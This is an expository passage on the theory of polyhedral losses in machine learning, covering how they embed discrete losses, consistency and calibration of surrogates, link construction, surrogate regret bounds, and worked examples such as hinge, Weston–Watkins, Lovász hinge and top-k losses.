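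Suppose some loss elicits this property, and let G be its convex function. The bundle looks the same after any rotation about the central straw, so the average of G over all rotations must also give a loss that elicits the property. This average is constant on every horizontal circle centred on the central straw, so its horizontal slope at each point must point directly towards or away from that straw. Each report corresponds to a single subgradient, so the slope must also stay the same along each straw. But the direction towards the central straw changes along a leaning straw, so both conditions hold only if the horizontal slope is zero everywhere. The averaged function is then constant on each horizontal plane, and its loss does not distinguish between the straws.

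## 2019 to 2024: what polyhedral losses elicit

There is no general theorem for which properties made of several numbers are elicitable, but there is a complete answer for one large class of losses, the polyhedral losses. A polyhedral loss L(u, y) depends on a report u, which is a list of d numbers, and an outcome y from a finite set. For each outcome, the loss is the largest of finitely many linear functions of u, which may include constants, so its graph is a convex surface made of flat pieces. Losses here are never negative. Absolute error and the pinball loss for quantiles are both polyhedral.

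Finocchiaro, Frongillo and Waggoner (2019) proved in *An Embedding Framework for Consistent Polyhedral Surrogates* that a polyhedral loss reveals little more than a choice from a finite list of answers, even though the forecaster can report any d numbers. Squared error, by contrast, reveals the mean, which varies continuously with the forecaster's belief. Their interest came from machine learning, where algorithms can minimise a convex loss over numbers much more easily than a loss over a finite list. They extended the theory in a longer paper, published in a journal in 2024.

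### Hinge loss and the 0–1 loss

Suppose the outcome y is 1 or −1 and the forecaster may report any number u. Hinge loss, best known from the learning method called the support vector machine, is

L(u, y) = max(0, 1 − uy).

Let q be the probability that y = 1. For reports between −1 and 1, the expected loss is

q(1 − u) + (1 − q)(1 + u) = 1 + (1 − 2q)u,

which falls as u increases if q is above ½ and rises if q is below ½. For reports above 1, the loss is zero when y = 1 and 1 + u when y = −1. The expected loss there is (1 − q)(1 + u), which rises with u unless q = 1. Reports below −1 are the mirror image.

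| Probability that y = 1 | Optimal reports |
|---|---|
| 0 | Every u ≤ −1 |
| Between 0 and ½ | −1 |
| ½ | Every u from −1 to 1 |
| Between ½ and 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Every u ≥ 1 |

Unless the two outcomes are equally likely or one is certain, the forecaster reports the more likely one, so the report is the same for q = 0.6 as for q = 0.9. The loss for a report of −1 or 1 is 0 when the report is right and 2 when it is wrong, which is twice the 0–1 loss.

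A set of reports is representative if it contains an optimal report for every distribution. The set {−1, 1} is representative for hinge loss. In general, a loss L embeds a discrete loss ℓ if every answer r in some representative set of ℓ has its own point φ(r) in the report space, such that

- L(φ(r), y) = ℓ(r, y) for every outcome y;
- φ(r) is optimal for L under exactly those distributions for which r is optimal for ℓ.

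Hinge loss meets both conditions for twice the 0–1 loss if each guess stays where it is, with φ(r) = r.

The definition needs only a representative set because some discrete losses include redundant answers. Suppose a wrong guess has a loss of 2 and abstaining has a loss of 1. Abstaining is optimal only when q = ½, and then both guesses are optimal too. Hinge loss also embeds this loss, with or without a point for abstaining. The 2019 paper assumed that the discrete loss had no redundant answers, and the later, longer paper by Finocchiaro and colleagues dropped that assumption. Between the two papers, in 2020, Yutong Wang and Clayton Scott studied the size of the smallest representative set, which they called the "embedding cardinality".

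### One report from each set

The hinge table has only five rows, although q can take infinitely many values. Every polyhedral loss likewise has only finitely many sets of optimal reports and therefore embeds a discrete loss.

To see why there are finitely many, suppose we choose one linear piece of the loss for each outcome. The reports at which every chosen piece is the largest for its outcome form a region with flat sides, which may be unbounded or empty. There are finitely many ways to choose the pieces, so finitely many of these regions cover the report space. Within a region, each outcome's loss is linear, so the expected loss under any distribution is also linear.

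A linear function that never falls below zero on such a region attains its minimum on an entire face, which can be a corner, an edge, a higher-dimensional side or the whole region. The optimal reports under p are therefore the union of these faces over the regions where the minimum is lowest. The regions don't depend on p, and together they have finitely many faces, so only finitely many unions are possible.

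For hinge loss, the regions are the reports up to −1, from −1 to 1, and from 1 upwards. Their faces are these three regions and the points −1 and 1, which are the five sets in the table.

The argument relies on losses never being negative. The loss −uy, which can be negative, is linear for each outcome but has no optimal report unless the two outcomes are equally likely, because a more extreme report always does better. Finocchiaro and colleagues prove the result differently, by treating the regions as a power diagram of the report space. Changing the probabilities tilts the flat pieces of the expected loss, but the creases between them stay in place as long as the same outcomes remain possible.

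Let S be a finite set formed by picking one report from each set of optimal reports. Whatever the forecaster believes, S contains an optimal report, so S is representative. Let ℓ be the loss L restricted to S. Under every distribution, the lowest expected loss within S equals the lowest expected loss overall, so ℓ and L have the same Bayes risk. A report in S is therefore optimal for ℓ exactly when it is optimal for L. Mapping each report in S to itself satisfies both conditions, so L embeds ℓ.

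The resulting list of answers can be longer than necessary. From the hinge table, someone might pick −5, −1, 0, 1 and 5, although −1 and 1 are enough. Finocchiaro and colleagues suggest listing the corners of the regions. If the regions have corners, every face contains at least one, so the corners form a representative set, and one can then remove any redundant ones. Some regions have no corners because moving the report in a certain direction never changes the loss. Fixing one coordinate can eliminate such a direction.

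### Medians and quartiles of three outcomes

Absolute error, |u − y|, has corners at the outcomes. If the outcomes are 0, 1 and 2, with probabilities p₀, p₁ and p₂, the embedded loss has the three answers 0, 1 and 2. The table also includes two reports between those answers.

| Report | Loss if y = 0 | Loss if y = 1 | Loss if y = 2 | Optimal when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | p₀ ≥ ½ |
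| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | p₀ = ½ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | p₀ ≤ ½ and p₂ ≤ ½ |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | p₂ = ½ |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | p₂ ≥ ½ |

On the triangle of distributions, the reports 0, 1 and 2 have the same level sets as the medians of the parcel's delay, which are two small triangles with a parallelogram between them. The level set of 0.5 is only the edge where p₀ = ½. Absolute error is linear between the reports 0 and 1, so for every outcome the loss for 0.5 is the average of their losses, and its expected loss is halfway between theirs. If either 0 or 1 has a lower expected loss than the other, it also beats 0.5, so 0.5 can be optimal only when 0 and 1 are both optimal. The same holds for every other report between 0 and 1.

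There are six sets of optimal reports. Three contain a single report each, and two are the intervals from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2. The sixth is the interval from 0 to 2, which is optimal when 0 and 2 each have probability ½. It consists of two regions, which is why the proof needs unions of faces.

When the forecaster reports a pair of numbers (a, b), up to four answers can surround the report. Suppose the loss is the pinball loss for the lower quartile applied to a, plus the pinball loss for the upper quartile applied to b. The creases are the lines where a or b equals 0, 1 or 2, so the corners are nine pairs of whole numbers. Three of them, (1, 0), (2, 0) and (2, 1), are never optimal because the lower quartile cannot exceed the upper one. The loss embeds a discrete loss whose answers are the other six pairs.

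| Answer (a, b) | Optimal when |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | p₀ ≥ ¾ |
| (0, 1) | ¼ ≤ p₀ ≤ ¾ and p₂ ≤ ¼ |
| (0, 2) | p₀ ≥ ¼ and p₂ ≥ ¼ |
| (1, 1) | p₀ ≤ ¼ and p₂ ≤ ¼ |
| (1, 2) | p₀ ≤ ¼ and ¼ ≤ p₂ ≤ ¾ |
| (2, 2) | p₂ ≥ ¾ |

The report (0.5, 1) is optimal only when p₀ = ¼ and p₂ is at most ¼. These distributions form the edge between the cells of (0, 1) and (1, 1). The report (0.5, 1.5) lies in the middle of the square formed by four answers and is optimal for only one distribution, (¼, ½, ¼), where the cells of those four answers meet.

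### Putting a price on every bet

Every discrete loss also has a polyhedral loss that embeds it. Let ℓ be a discrete loss with Bayes risk B. Giving the answer r is like accepting a free bet that pays −ℓ(r, y) when the outcome is y. The client can also offer every other bet, if each is priced so high that no forecaster would do better by buying it than by giving the best original answer.

Suppose the bet u pays u_y when the outcome is y. A forecaster who believes p and buys it for a price c has an expected loss of c − u · p. For this to be at least B(p) under every belief, the price must be at least

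C(u) = max over p of [u · p + B(p)].

The function C is the convex conjugate of −B. Charging exactly this price gives the loss

L(u, y) = C(u) − u_y.

This loss is polyhedral. Within each cell of the power diagram for ℓ, B(p) is linear in p, and so is u · p + B(p), so its maximum over the cell is attained at a corner. C(u) is therefore the largest of the values u · v + B(v) over all corners v of the cells, and each of these is linear in u. The loss is also never negative. Taking p to be certainty about y in the formula for C shows that C(u) − u_y is at least the Bayes risk when y is certain, which is zero or more.

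To embed ℓ, first leave out any answer that is never optimal. Place each remaining answer r at the point −ℓ(r), the list of its losses with the signs reversed. The price of this bet is

C(−ℓ(r)) = max over p of [B(p) − ℓ(r; p)].

The expression in brackets is never positive, and it is zero wherever r is optimal, so its maximum is zero. The loss at −ℓ(r) is then ℓ(r, y) for every outcome y, as the first condition requires. The construction ensures that no report has an expected loss below B(p). The report −ℓ(r) has expected loss B(p) exactly when r is optimal for ℓ, which is the second condition. Two answers with identical losses share a point, but a representative set needs only one of them.

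Finocchiaro and colleagues prove the theorem by taking the conjugate twice, which gives back −B. They note that similar constructions had appeared in work on prediction markets and on adversarial prediction, where a learner prepares for the worst distribution consistent with the data. John Duchi and co-authors had published essentially the same formula in 2018, but discussed its use for classification only when the Bayes risk is strictly concave, which excludes discrete losses.

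For the 0–1 loss with two outcomes, labelled 1 and 2, the Bayes risk is the smaller of p₁ and p₂. The corners of the cells are the two certainties, where the Bayes risk is 0, and the even split, where it is ½. The price is therefore

C(u) = max(u₁, u₂, (u₁ + u₂ + 1)/2).

Subtracting u₁ or u₂ leaves only the difference t = u₁ − u₂:

L(u, 1) = max(0, (1 − t)/2, −t), L(u, 2) = max(0, (1 + t)/2, t).

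A guess of 1 has a loss of 0 if right and 1 if wrong, so its point is (0, −1), where t = 1. A guess of 2 has the point (−1, 0), where t = −1. The next table compares this loss with half of hinge loss, where outcome 1 has label 1 and outcome 2 has label −1.

| t | New loss, outcome 1 | New loss, outcome 2 | Half of hinge, outcome 1 | Half of hinge, outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
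| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

The two losses are equal for reports between −1 and 1. Outside this range, the new loss rises twice as fast when the report is wrong, but the optimal reports are the same for every probability. Both losses assign the same pairs of penalties to the two outcomes, though sometimes for different reports. For example, a report of 3 under half of hinge loss gives the same penalty for each outcome as a report of 2 under the new loss.

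The 0–1 loss with three outcomes has three kite-shaped cells. Their corners are the three corners of the triangle, the midpoints of its sides and its centre. So C(u) is the largest of seven terms: the three payments uᵢ, the three terms (uᵢ + uⱼ + 1)/2 for pairs of outcomes, and (u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + 2)/3. With n outcomes there are 2ⁿ − 1 terms, one for each non-empty set of outcomes. The bet (0, 0, 0), which never pays, costs ⅔. Guessing the most likely outcome has a lower expected loss unless all three outcomes are equally likely, in which case any guess also has an expected loss of ⅔.

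Adding the same amount to every payment raises the price by that amount and leaves the loss unchanged. The client can therefore fix one payment at zero, so a discrete loss with n outcomes needs at most n − 1 reported numbers and may need fewer. For the three-outcome median, the construction gives a loss with two reported numbers, but absolute error embeds the same three answers with one. Fixing the payment for outcome 2 at zero puts the answers 0, 1 and 2 at the points (2, 1), (0, 1) and (−2, −1) in the plane. Absolute error allows only the bets on the two line segments joining these points in order, while the construction sets a price for every point in the plane.

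### Matching Bayes risks

If a loss L has an optimal report for every distribution, then L embeds a discrete loss ℓ exactly when their Bayes risks are the same function of the distribution. An embedding can therefore be verified by comparing these two functions, instead of comparing optimal reports distribution by distribution as in the definition.

If L embeds ℓ, then for every distribution p, some answer r in the representative set is optimal for ℓ. The point φ(r) is then optimal for L and has the same expected loss, so L and ℓ have the same Bayes risk at p.

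For the converse, suppose both losses have the Bayes risk B. Because ℓ is discrete, the graph of B is a roof made of finitely many flat panels. Each report has a sheet, the graph of its expected loss over all distributions. Take one panel and the answer r whose sheet contains it, and let p be a distribution strictly inside the cell below the panel. Some report u is optimal for L at p, so its sheet touches the roof above p and never lies below the roof. If the sheet were tilted relative to the panel, it would pass below the panel on one side of p. So it contains the whole panel, and u and r have the same loss for every outcome. Placing r at u, and doing the same for the other panels, gives an embedding. The first condition holds because the losses of r and u agree, and the second because L and ℓ also have the same minimum expected loss at every distribution.

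For example, the Bayes risk is 2 min(q, 1 − q) for hinge loss and min(q, 1 − q) for 0–1 loss. This is enough to show that hinge loss embeds twice the 0–1 loss.

The second half of the proof uses nothing about ℓ except its flat panels. It therefore applies to any loss with a piecewise linear Bayes risk, even if no discrete loss is given in advance. For a loss L that has an optimal report for every distribution over finitely many outcomes, the following statements are equivalent:

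- L embeds a discrete loss;
- L has a finite representative set;
- the Bayes risk of L is piecewise linear, with finitely many pieces;
- finitely many level sets of L have full dimension, and together they cover the simplex.

On the triangle, a level set has full dimension if it has area. Each such level set lies below one panel of the roof.

The panels also determine the discrete loss that L embeds, except for the names of its answers and any redundant answers. A smallest representative set contains one report for each panel, and that report's losses are the heights of the extended panel above the corners. Every smallest representative set therefore has the same collection of losses, which Finocchiaro and colleagues call the "trim" of L. They give the example of hinge loss with a second reported number that has no effect. The smallest representative sets are then {(−1, a), (1, b)} for any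 numbers a and b, but the losses are always those of −1 and 1.

### Cells, edges and corners

The cells of a discrete loss form a power diagram, by Lambert and Shoham's theorem, so the full-dimensional level sets of a polyhedral loss are also the cells of a power diagram. Conversely, every power diagram on the simplex comes from a discrete loss, and adding a constant makes this loss non-negative. The conjugate construction then gives a polyhedral loss with the same cells. Polyhedral losses and discrete losses therefore produce exactly the same divisions of the simplex, however many numbers the forecaster reports. For instance, no polyhedral loss has the pinwheel as its set of cells.

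The remaining reports have level sets smaller than cells. Suppose one of them, u, is optimal for at least one distribution. Its level set is convex. Take a distribution p in the middle of this set, and let r be an embedded answer that is optimal at p. Over the level set of u, the sheet of u coincides with the roof, so it never lies above the sheet of r. The two sheets meet at p. Since both are flat and p is in the middle of the set, they meet over the whole set. Therefore, r is optimal for every distribution for which u is optimal.

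If the level set of u contains an inner point of the cell of r, the two sheets are identical, by the argument about tilted sheets, and u duplicates r. Otherwise the level set of u lies on the boundary of the cell and is a complete face of it, which on the triangle means an edge or a corner. These boundaries include the sides of the simplex, where some outcome is impossible, which is why a report of 5 is optimal under hinge loss when y is certain to be 1, even though 5 does not lie between the two embedded guesses.

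Strictly speaking, a polyhedral loss elicits a larger property than the finite one it embeds. The additional reports are correct only on boundaries or duplicate an embedded answer. Finocchiaro and colleagues call embedding "only a slight departure from direct elicitation". Without the extra reports, only a few isolated points would remain, and the loss could not be convex on a continuous space.

A polyhedral loss also cannot elicit the mean when there are finitely many outcomes, because distributions in the same cell have different means but the same optimal report. It can elicit a rounded mean. For example, if the outcome is 1 when an event happens and 0 when it does not, the mean is the event's probability, q. For each outcome, let the loss equal the squared error at the reports −0.1, 0, 0.1 and so on up to 1.1, with straight lines joining neighbouring values and the first and last lines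 extended outwards. This loss is polyhedral, and its optimal report is q rounded to the nearest tenth. Between two neighbouring tenths, the loss is a weighted average of the losses at the ends, so an intermediate report is optimal only when q is halfway between them.

The Bayes risk of squared error is the smooth curve q(1 − q). Rounding reports to tenths replaces it with a piecewise linear curve, the minimum of the tangents to the original at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Rounding to hundredths gives more line segments and a closer approximation, but the forecaster still chooses from a finite list.

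### Curved losses and infinitely many outcomes

A loss can have a piecewise linear Bayes risk without being polyhedral. For example, suppose we add (|u| − 1)² to hinge loss for reports below −1 or above 1. The new loss is still convex, but its graph is curved outside the interval from −1 to 1. Under hinge loss, some report in that interval is optimal for every q, so the added term leaves the Bayes risk at 2 min(q, 1 − q), and the new loss still embeds twice the 0–1 loss. The optimal reports change only when the forecaster is certain. If q = 1, for example, the only optimal report is now 1, whereas every report from 1 upwards was optimal under hinge loss.

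Unlike hinge loss, logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−uy)), has no finite representative set of reports. When q is strictly between 0 and 1, its only optimal report is log(q/(1 − q)), which is 0.41 for q = 0.6 and 2.20 for q = 0.9, so each of these probabilities has a different optimal report. The Bayes risk is Shannon's entropy, which is curved everywhere, so logistic loss embeds no discrete loss. The sign of its optimal report still identifies the more likely label, so a loss can be useful for a discrete task without embedding the corresponding discrete loss.

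An embedding is impossible if any part of the Bayes risk is curved. The farmer who wants the exact probability of frost only when it is below 0.2 still needs infinitely many possible reports for that range.

With infinitely many outcomes, even a loss that is piecewise linear for every outcome can elicit a property with a continuum of values. Absolute error elicits the median of a density on the line, which can be any real number. If the outcomes are limited to 0, 1/k, 2/k, ..., 1, absolute error embeds a discrete loss with k + 1 answers. As k increases, each cell of distributions that share a median corresponds to a smaller range of the outcome.

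## 2019 to 2026: polyhedral losses for classification and ranking

A program that labels images or ranks search results chooses from a finite list of answers, so a discrete loss naturally measures its errors. Minimizing a discrete loss over training data is usually intractable. A small change to the model typically changes none of its answers and so leaves the total loss the same, which gives an algorithm that works in small steps no direction to follow. Designers therefore train the model with a surrogate, a convex loss whose reports are lists of numbers, and use a link function ψ to turn each report into an answer. With hinge loss, for example, the model produces a number u, and the usual link is the sign of u.

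A surrogate with its link is consistent for a target loss if, whatever the distribution of the data, driving the expected surrogate loss to its minimum also drives the expected target loss to its minimum. This definition concerns whole models, which give a report for every image or search query. When there are finitely many outcomes, an equivalent condition called calibration looks at one distribution p of the outcome at a time. It requires that

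inf L(u; p) over reports u that link to a wrong answer > inf L(u; p) over all reports u.

In words, a report that leads to a wrong answer can't come arbitrarily close to the lowest expected loss.

One way to get a consistent surrogate is to elicit a property that determines the best prediction. Agarwal and Agarwal (2015), in *On Consistent Surrogate Risk Minimization and Property Elicitation*, made the first formal connection between surrogates and elicitable properties, and their examples include search rankings. A common target for search rankings assigns a document of relevance y a gain of 2^y − 1 and discounts the gains of documents further down the page. The best ranking sorts documents by expected gain, which squared error can elicit. Suppose document A certainly has relevance 1, while document B has relevance 2 with probability 0.4 and relevance 0 otherwise. Their expected gains are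 1 and 1.2, so B should come first, even though its mean relevance, 0.8, is lower than A's.

### Optimal and nearly optimal reports

Calibration is often hard to check directly. A simpler condition, indirect elicitation, requires only that the link ψ map every optimal report to a correct answer. Equivalently, the level set of each report u must lie inside the level set of the answer ψ(u). This condition does not restrict reports that are only close to optimal, which are usually all that an algorithm finds.

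Indirect elicitation holds for hinge loss with a link that maps a report u to 1 when u is at least 1 and to −1 otherwise, because reports strictly between −1 and 1 are optimal only when the labels are equally likely. But if label 1 has probability 0.8, a report of 0.99 is mapped to −1 even though its expected loss is 0.406, barely above the minimum of 0.4. Models whose reports approach 1 from below would approach the minimum surrogate loss and still be wrong 80% of the time. If the link switches at 0 instead, every report mapped to −1 has an expected loss of more than 1.

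For some losses, no link works. Khurana, Kimpara and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Conditions for Differentiable Surrogate Losses*, give an example in which the target allows abstaining for a loss of ¼. Abstaining is then correct when the probability q of label 1 is between ¼ and ¾. Their surrogate is (1 − uy)² + |u|, with expected loss

1 + u² − 2(2q − 1)u + |u|.

The optimal report is 0 when q is between ¼ and ¾, and 2q − 1.5 when q is higher. So 0 must link to abstaining. A report of 0.02 must link to 1 because it is optimal at q = 0.76, and the same goes for every smaller positive report. At q = 0.5, however, the only correct answer is to abstain, yet the expected loss of these reports gets arbitrarily close to the minimum as they approach 0, even though they link to 1.

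Polyhedral losses do not have this problem. Finocchiaro and colleagues proved that if a polyhedral loss indirectly elicits the target property with some link, it is consistent for the target with a suitable link, possibly a different one. A designer can therefore compare level sets to determine whether a polyhedral loss is usable for the target.

### Building the link

A polyhedral loss has only finitely many sets of optimal reports, and the proof constructs the link from them. If the loss embeds the target, each optimal set U has a list of the answers whose embedded points lie in U. These answers are correct whenever U is the optimal set. The proof then thickens each set by a small distance ε and requires every report covered by thickened sets to link to an answer on all of their lists. If several answers remain, the link can use any of them.

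At least one answer always remains. If several optimal sets share a report u, some embedded answer is optimal for every distribution for which u is optimal, so its point lies in all of these sets and the answer is on all their lists. Thickening could create new overlaps, but because there are finitely many sets and all have flat sides, a small enough ε doesn't make sets overlap if they had no report in common. This step fails for the surrogate with the |u| term because it has infinitely many optimal sets, some arbitrarily close to 0.

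For hinge loss, the optimal set {1} allows only the answer 1, {−1} allows only −1, and the interval between them allows both. With ε = ½, reports above ½ must link to 1 and reports below −½ must link to −1, while the rest can link to either. The sign link meets these conditions. The link that switches at 1 fails for every ε because it sends reports just below 1 to −1. Finocchiaro and colleagues show that a slightly more general version of the construction produces every consistent link for a polyhedral loss, so it can also be used to test proposed links.

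### How surrogate errors become target errors

Consistency guarantees the right answers only in the limit, and in practice it matters how quickly the target loss approaches its minimum. Define the regret of a report or an answer as its expected loss minus the lowest possible expected loss. In *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Polyhedral Losses* (2021), Frongillo and Waggoner proved that for any consistent polyhedral surrogate there is a constant c with

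target regret ≤ c × surrogate regret.

Halving the surrogate regret halves the bound on the target regret. The bound holds for each distribution of the outcome, and it also holds on average over images or queries.

For a fixed report, both regrets are linear in p within each cell of the embedded loss, because the same embedded answer is optimal throughout the cell. It is therefore enough to prove the bound at the corners of the cells, of which there are finitely many. Three constants then determine c:

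- ε, the link's separation, is the smallest distance between an optimal set and a report that links to a wrong answer.
- H, the Hoffman constant of the surrogate, is the largest ratio of a report's distance from the optimal set to its regret.
- C is the largest gap between the target losses of two answers.

A report that links to a wrong answer is at least ε from the optimal set, so its surrogate regret is at least ε/H. Its target regret is at most C, which gives c = CH/ε.

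For hinge loss with a switch at 0, the constants are C = 1, H = 2 and ε = 1, so c = 2. A direct calculation gives a better constant, c = 1. If the switch is at s, between 0 and 1, the best constant is 1/(1 − s). This grows without limit as s approaches 1, where consistency fails.

### The abstain loss and binary codes

Embeddings also show what a surrogate does when it is not consistent for its intended target. One can find the discrete loss that the surrogate embeds and compare its cells with the target's. The surrogate is consistent if every embedded cell lies inside a target cell. If an embedded cell crosses a target boundary, distributions on the two sides share an optimal report but have different correct answers, so no link can be right for both.

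Harish Ramaswamy and co-authors proposed a surrogate that gives each label its own code of 1s and −1s. Three kinds of weather need codes of length two, such as (1, 1) for sun, (1, −1) for rain and (−1, 1) for snow. A thousand labels need codes of length ten. The surrogate loss is the largest of the coordinates' hinge losses. Reporting the code for sun has a loss of 0 if it is sunny and 2 otherwise, while reporting (0, 0) always has a loss of 1.

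This surrogate embeds twice the classification loss that assigns ½ to abstaining, with (0, 0) as the point for abstaining, so it is consistent for classification with an abstain option. The forecaster reports (0, 0) whenever no label has a probability above ½, so the surrogate is not consistent in general for guessing the most likely label. It becomes consistent for that task if the most likely label always has a probability of at least ½.

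The original link abstains when any coordinate is between −½ and ½. Finocchiaro and colleagues recovered it from their construction by measuring distance as the largest absolute difference in any coordinate. Using the sum of the absolute differences instead gives another consistent link, which abstains when the absolute values of the coordinates add up to at most 1. For a report of (0.9, 0.4), the first link abstains and the second predicts "sun".

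### The Weston–Watkins hinge

Jason Weston and Chris Watkins extended the support vector machine to more than two labels with the loss

L(u, y) = Σ max(0, 1 − (u_y − u_i)), summed over the labels i other than y.

The Weston-Watkins hinge loss uses a score for each label, and is zero when the true label's score exceeds every other score by at least 1. The usual link picks the label with the highest score. In 2020 Yutong Wang and Clayton Scott showed that this loss embeds what they called the ordered partition problem, in which labels are ranked in groups and those in the same group are tied. The embedded loss depends on the number of labels in the top group, in the top two groups together, and so on through the group that contains the true label. It equals the sum of these counts, less 1 from the total.

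The table shows six of the 13 possible rankings of sun, rain and snow, with their expected losses under two distributions.

| Ranking | Scores | Loss if sun, rain, snow | Expected loss, (0.45, 0.40, 0.15) | Expected loss, (0.40, 0.45, 0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun, then the others tied | (1, 0, 0) | 0, 3, 3 | 1.65 | 1.80 |
| Rain, then the others tied | (0, 1, 0) | 3, 0, 3 | 1.80 | 1.65 |
| Sun and rain tied, then snow | (1, 1, 0) | 1, 1, 4 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
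| Sun, rain, snow | (2, 1, 0) | 0, 2, 5 | 1.55 | 1.65 |
| Rain, sun, snow | (1, 2, 0) | 2, 0, 5 | 1.65 | 1.55 |
| All tied | (0, 0, 0) | 2, 2, 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Under both distributions, the tie between sun and rain has a lower expected loss than each of the seven other rankings. The most likely label is sun under the first distribution and rain under the second, but the scores (1, 1, 0) are optimal for both. Whichever label the link assigns to these scores is wrong for one of the distributions, so the Weston–Watkins hinge is not consistent for the 0–1 loss.

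With three labels, two tie for first in the optimal ranking only if both have probabilities between ⅓ and ½. Excluding these distributions makes the loss consistent. The loss can therefore identify the most likely label under (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), where the surrogate with binary codes abstains.

### The Lovász hinge

In image segmentation, a model decides whether each pixel belongs to an object. The target loss is often a submodular function f of the set of wrong pixels, which means an extra error adds less when there are already more errors. For example, with two pixels, one error might have a loss of 1 and two errors a loss of 1.5. Yu and Blaschko proposed the Lovász hinge as a surrogate. It computes a hinge loss for each pixel, sorts these losses from largest to smallest, multiplies each by the increase in f when its pixel joins the ones before it, and adds up the results.

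In the example, a complete answer, which reports 1 or −1 for each pixel, has a loss of 0, 2 or 3 for zero, one or two errors. These are twice the target losses. Reporting (0, 0) always gives a loss of 1.5. If all four labelings of the two pixels are equally likely, every complete answer has an expected loss of 1.75, so (0, 0) is optimal. It stays optimal if any one labeling becomes slightly more likely, even though the target loss then has a single best answer. If two errors had a target loss of 2 instead, (0, 0) would always have a loss of 2 and never beat the best complete answer.

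Finocchiaro, Frongillo and Nueve (2025) prove in *Structured Prediction with Abstention via the Lovász Hinge* that the Lovász hinge is inconsistent for its intended target unless the target loss f is a sum of fixed penalties, one for each error. It instead embeds a problem in which the model can abstain on any subset of the predictions. Abstaining on exactly one prediction is redundant, because its loss is the average of the losses for the two ways of filling in that prediction.

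Thresholding each coordinate separately does not always give a consistent link for this problem. The thickening construction gives a family of links, each consistent for every submodular f that never decreases as errors are added and is zero when there are none. The results also cover functions f that depend on the true labeling, as in the Jaccard loss, which divides the number of wrong pixels by the number that are wrong or belong to the object. In experiments, the model often abstained in regions of high uncertainty. Combining the links with binary codes extends the method to more than two labels per prediction.

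### Naming the top k labels

In top-k classification, a model such as an image search names k labels, and the target loss is 1 if the true label is not among them. Yang and Koyejo showed that several piecewise-linear surrogates for this task were inconsistent, and suggested that no convex, piecewise-linear loss might be consistent. Anish Thilagar and co-authors then found the discrete losses that these surrogates embed. All are losses for variants of the top-k problem in which the model can name fewer labels or express different degrees of confidence.

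One of the surrogates embeds a loss for predicting a set T of at most k labels. The loss is 0 if T contains the true label and (k + 1)/(k + 1 − |T|) otherwise, where |T| is the number of labels in T. For k = 2, a miss has a loss of 1, 1.5 or 3 when T has zero, one or two labels. If four labels have probabilities 0.70, 0.12, 0.10 and 0.08, predicting only the first has an expected loss of 0.45, and predicting the first two has an expected loss of 0.54. The model therefore predicts only the first label, and its report need not show which label is second most likely. This might suit a search engine that can sell the unused space to advertisers.

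Every discrete loss has a consistent polyhedral surrogate, so one must also exist for the original top-k problem. Thilagar and co-authors obtained it by setting a price for every bet, as in the general embedding construction:

L(u, y) = max(u₍₁₎, max over m > k of [1 − k/m + (u₍₁₎ + … + u₍ₘ₎)/m]) − u_y,

where u₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th largest score. The simplest link, which names the k labels with the highest scores, turned out to be consistent.

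### Smooth losses and the square root

Many standard surrogates, such as squared and logistic loss, are smooth, meaning their slope changes gradually. Algorithms that follow the slope can minimize smooth convex losses faster than losses with corners. But with smooth surrogates, small surrogate errors can lead to much larger target errors.

Under the squared loss (1 − uy)², the optimal report is m = 2q − 1 and the surrogate regret is (u − m)². Suppose q = 0.505, so that m = 0.01. A report just below 0 has a surrogate regret of about 0.0001 but links to the wrong label, which has a target regret of 0.01. The target regret can therefore be as large as the square root of the surrogate regret. Under hinge loss with the sign link, a target regret of 0.01 requires a surrogate regret of at least 0.01. *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Polyhedral Losses* also shows that losses that are smooth and strongly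 convex near the relevant reports can do no better than the square root. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, finds the same rate for broad families of smooth losses with two or more labels. If a smooth surrogate's regret falls as 1/n with n examples, the bound on target regret may fall only as 1/√n.

Cao, Bao and colleagues (2025) proved in *Establishing Linear Surrogate Regret Bounds for Convex Smooth Losses* that this trade-off, which many researchers had believed unavoidable, can be avoided. They constructed a smooth convex surrogate with a linear regret bound for each discrete target. The embedding construction takes the convex conjugate of −B, where B is the target's Bayes risk. Cao and colleagues add a strongly convex function, such as negative entropy, to −B before taking the conjugate. Strong convexity makes the conjugate smooth, and the corners of −B keep reports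 for different answers apart.

For the 0–1 loss with two labels, adding m²/2 gives

L(u, y) = ½ max(0, |u| − ½)² − uy + 1.

The optimal report is m + ½ when label 1 is more likely and m − ½ when label −1 is. If label 1 has probability 0.499 or 0.501, the optimal report is −0.502 or 0.502, compared with −0.002 or 0.002 under squared loss. The loss is linear between −½ and ½, so it is not strongly convex there and the lower bound doesn't apply. A report with the wrong sign has a surrogate regret of at least |m|/2 and a target regret of |m|, so c = 2. Unlike with hinge loss, the optimal report also determines the probability of each label.

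For a target with N answers, the construction assigns a weight to each answer, and the link picks the answer with the greatest weight. The surrogate regret is at least the weighted average of the answers' target regrets. The greatest weight is at least 1/N, so c is at most N. This bound is weak for naming 5 labels out of 100, because N is about 75 million, but spreading the weight over as few answers as possible reduces c to at most 101. For ordinary classification with K labels, the link picks the label with the highest score, and each training step needs an extra calculation that takes time proportional to K log K.

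These results weaken the argument for polyhedral surrogates that rests on regret alone. Polyhedral losses still have the advantage that their level sets completely determine whether they are consistent. Khurana and colleagues looked for similar tests for convex differentiable losses, assuming that for each outcome the best reports form a non-empty, bounded set. They proved that indirect elicitation is enough for consistency when the report is a single number. This gave them a differentiable surrogate for the median of three ordered outcomes. With probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, its optimal report is (p₁ − p₃)/p₂ when this is between −1 and 1, which is true exactly when the middle outcome is a median.

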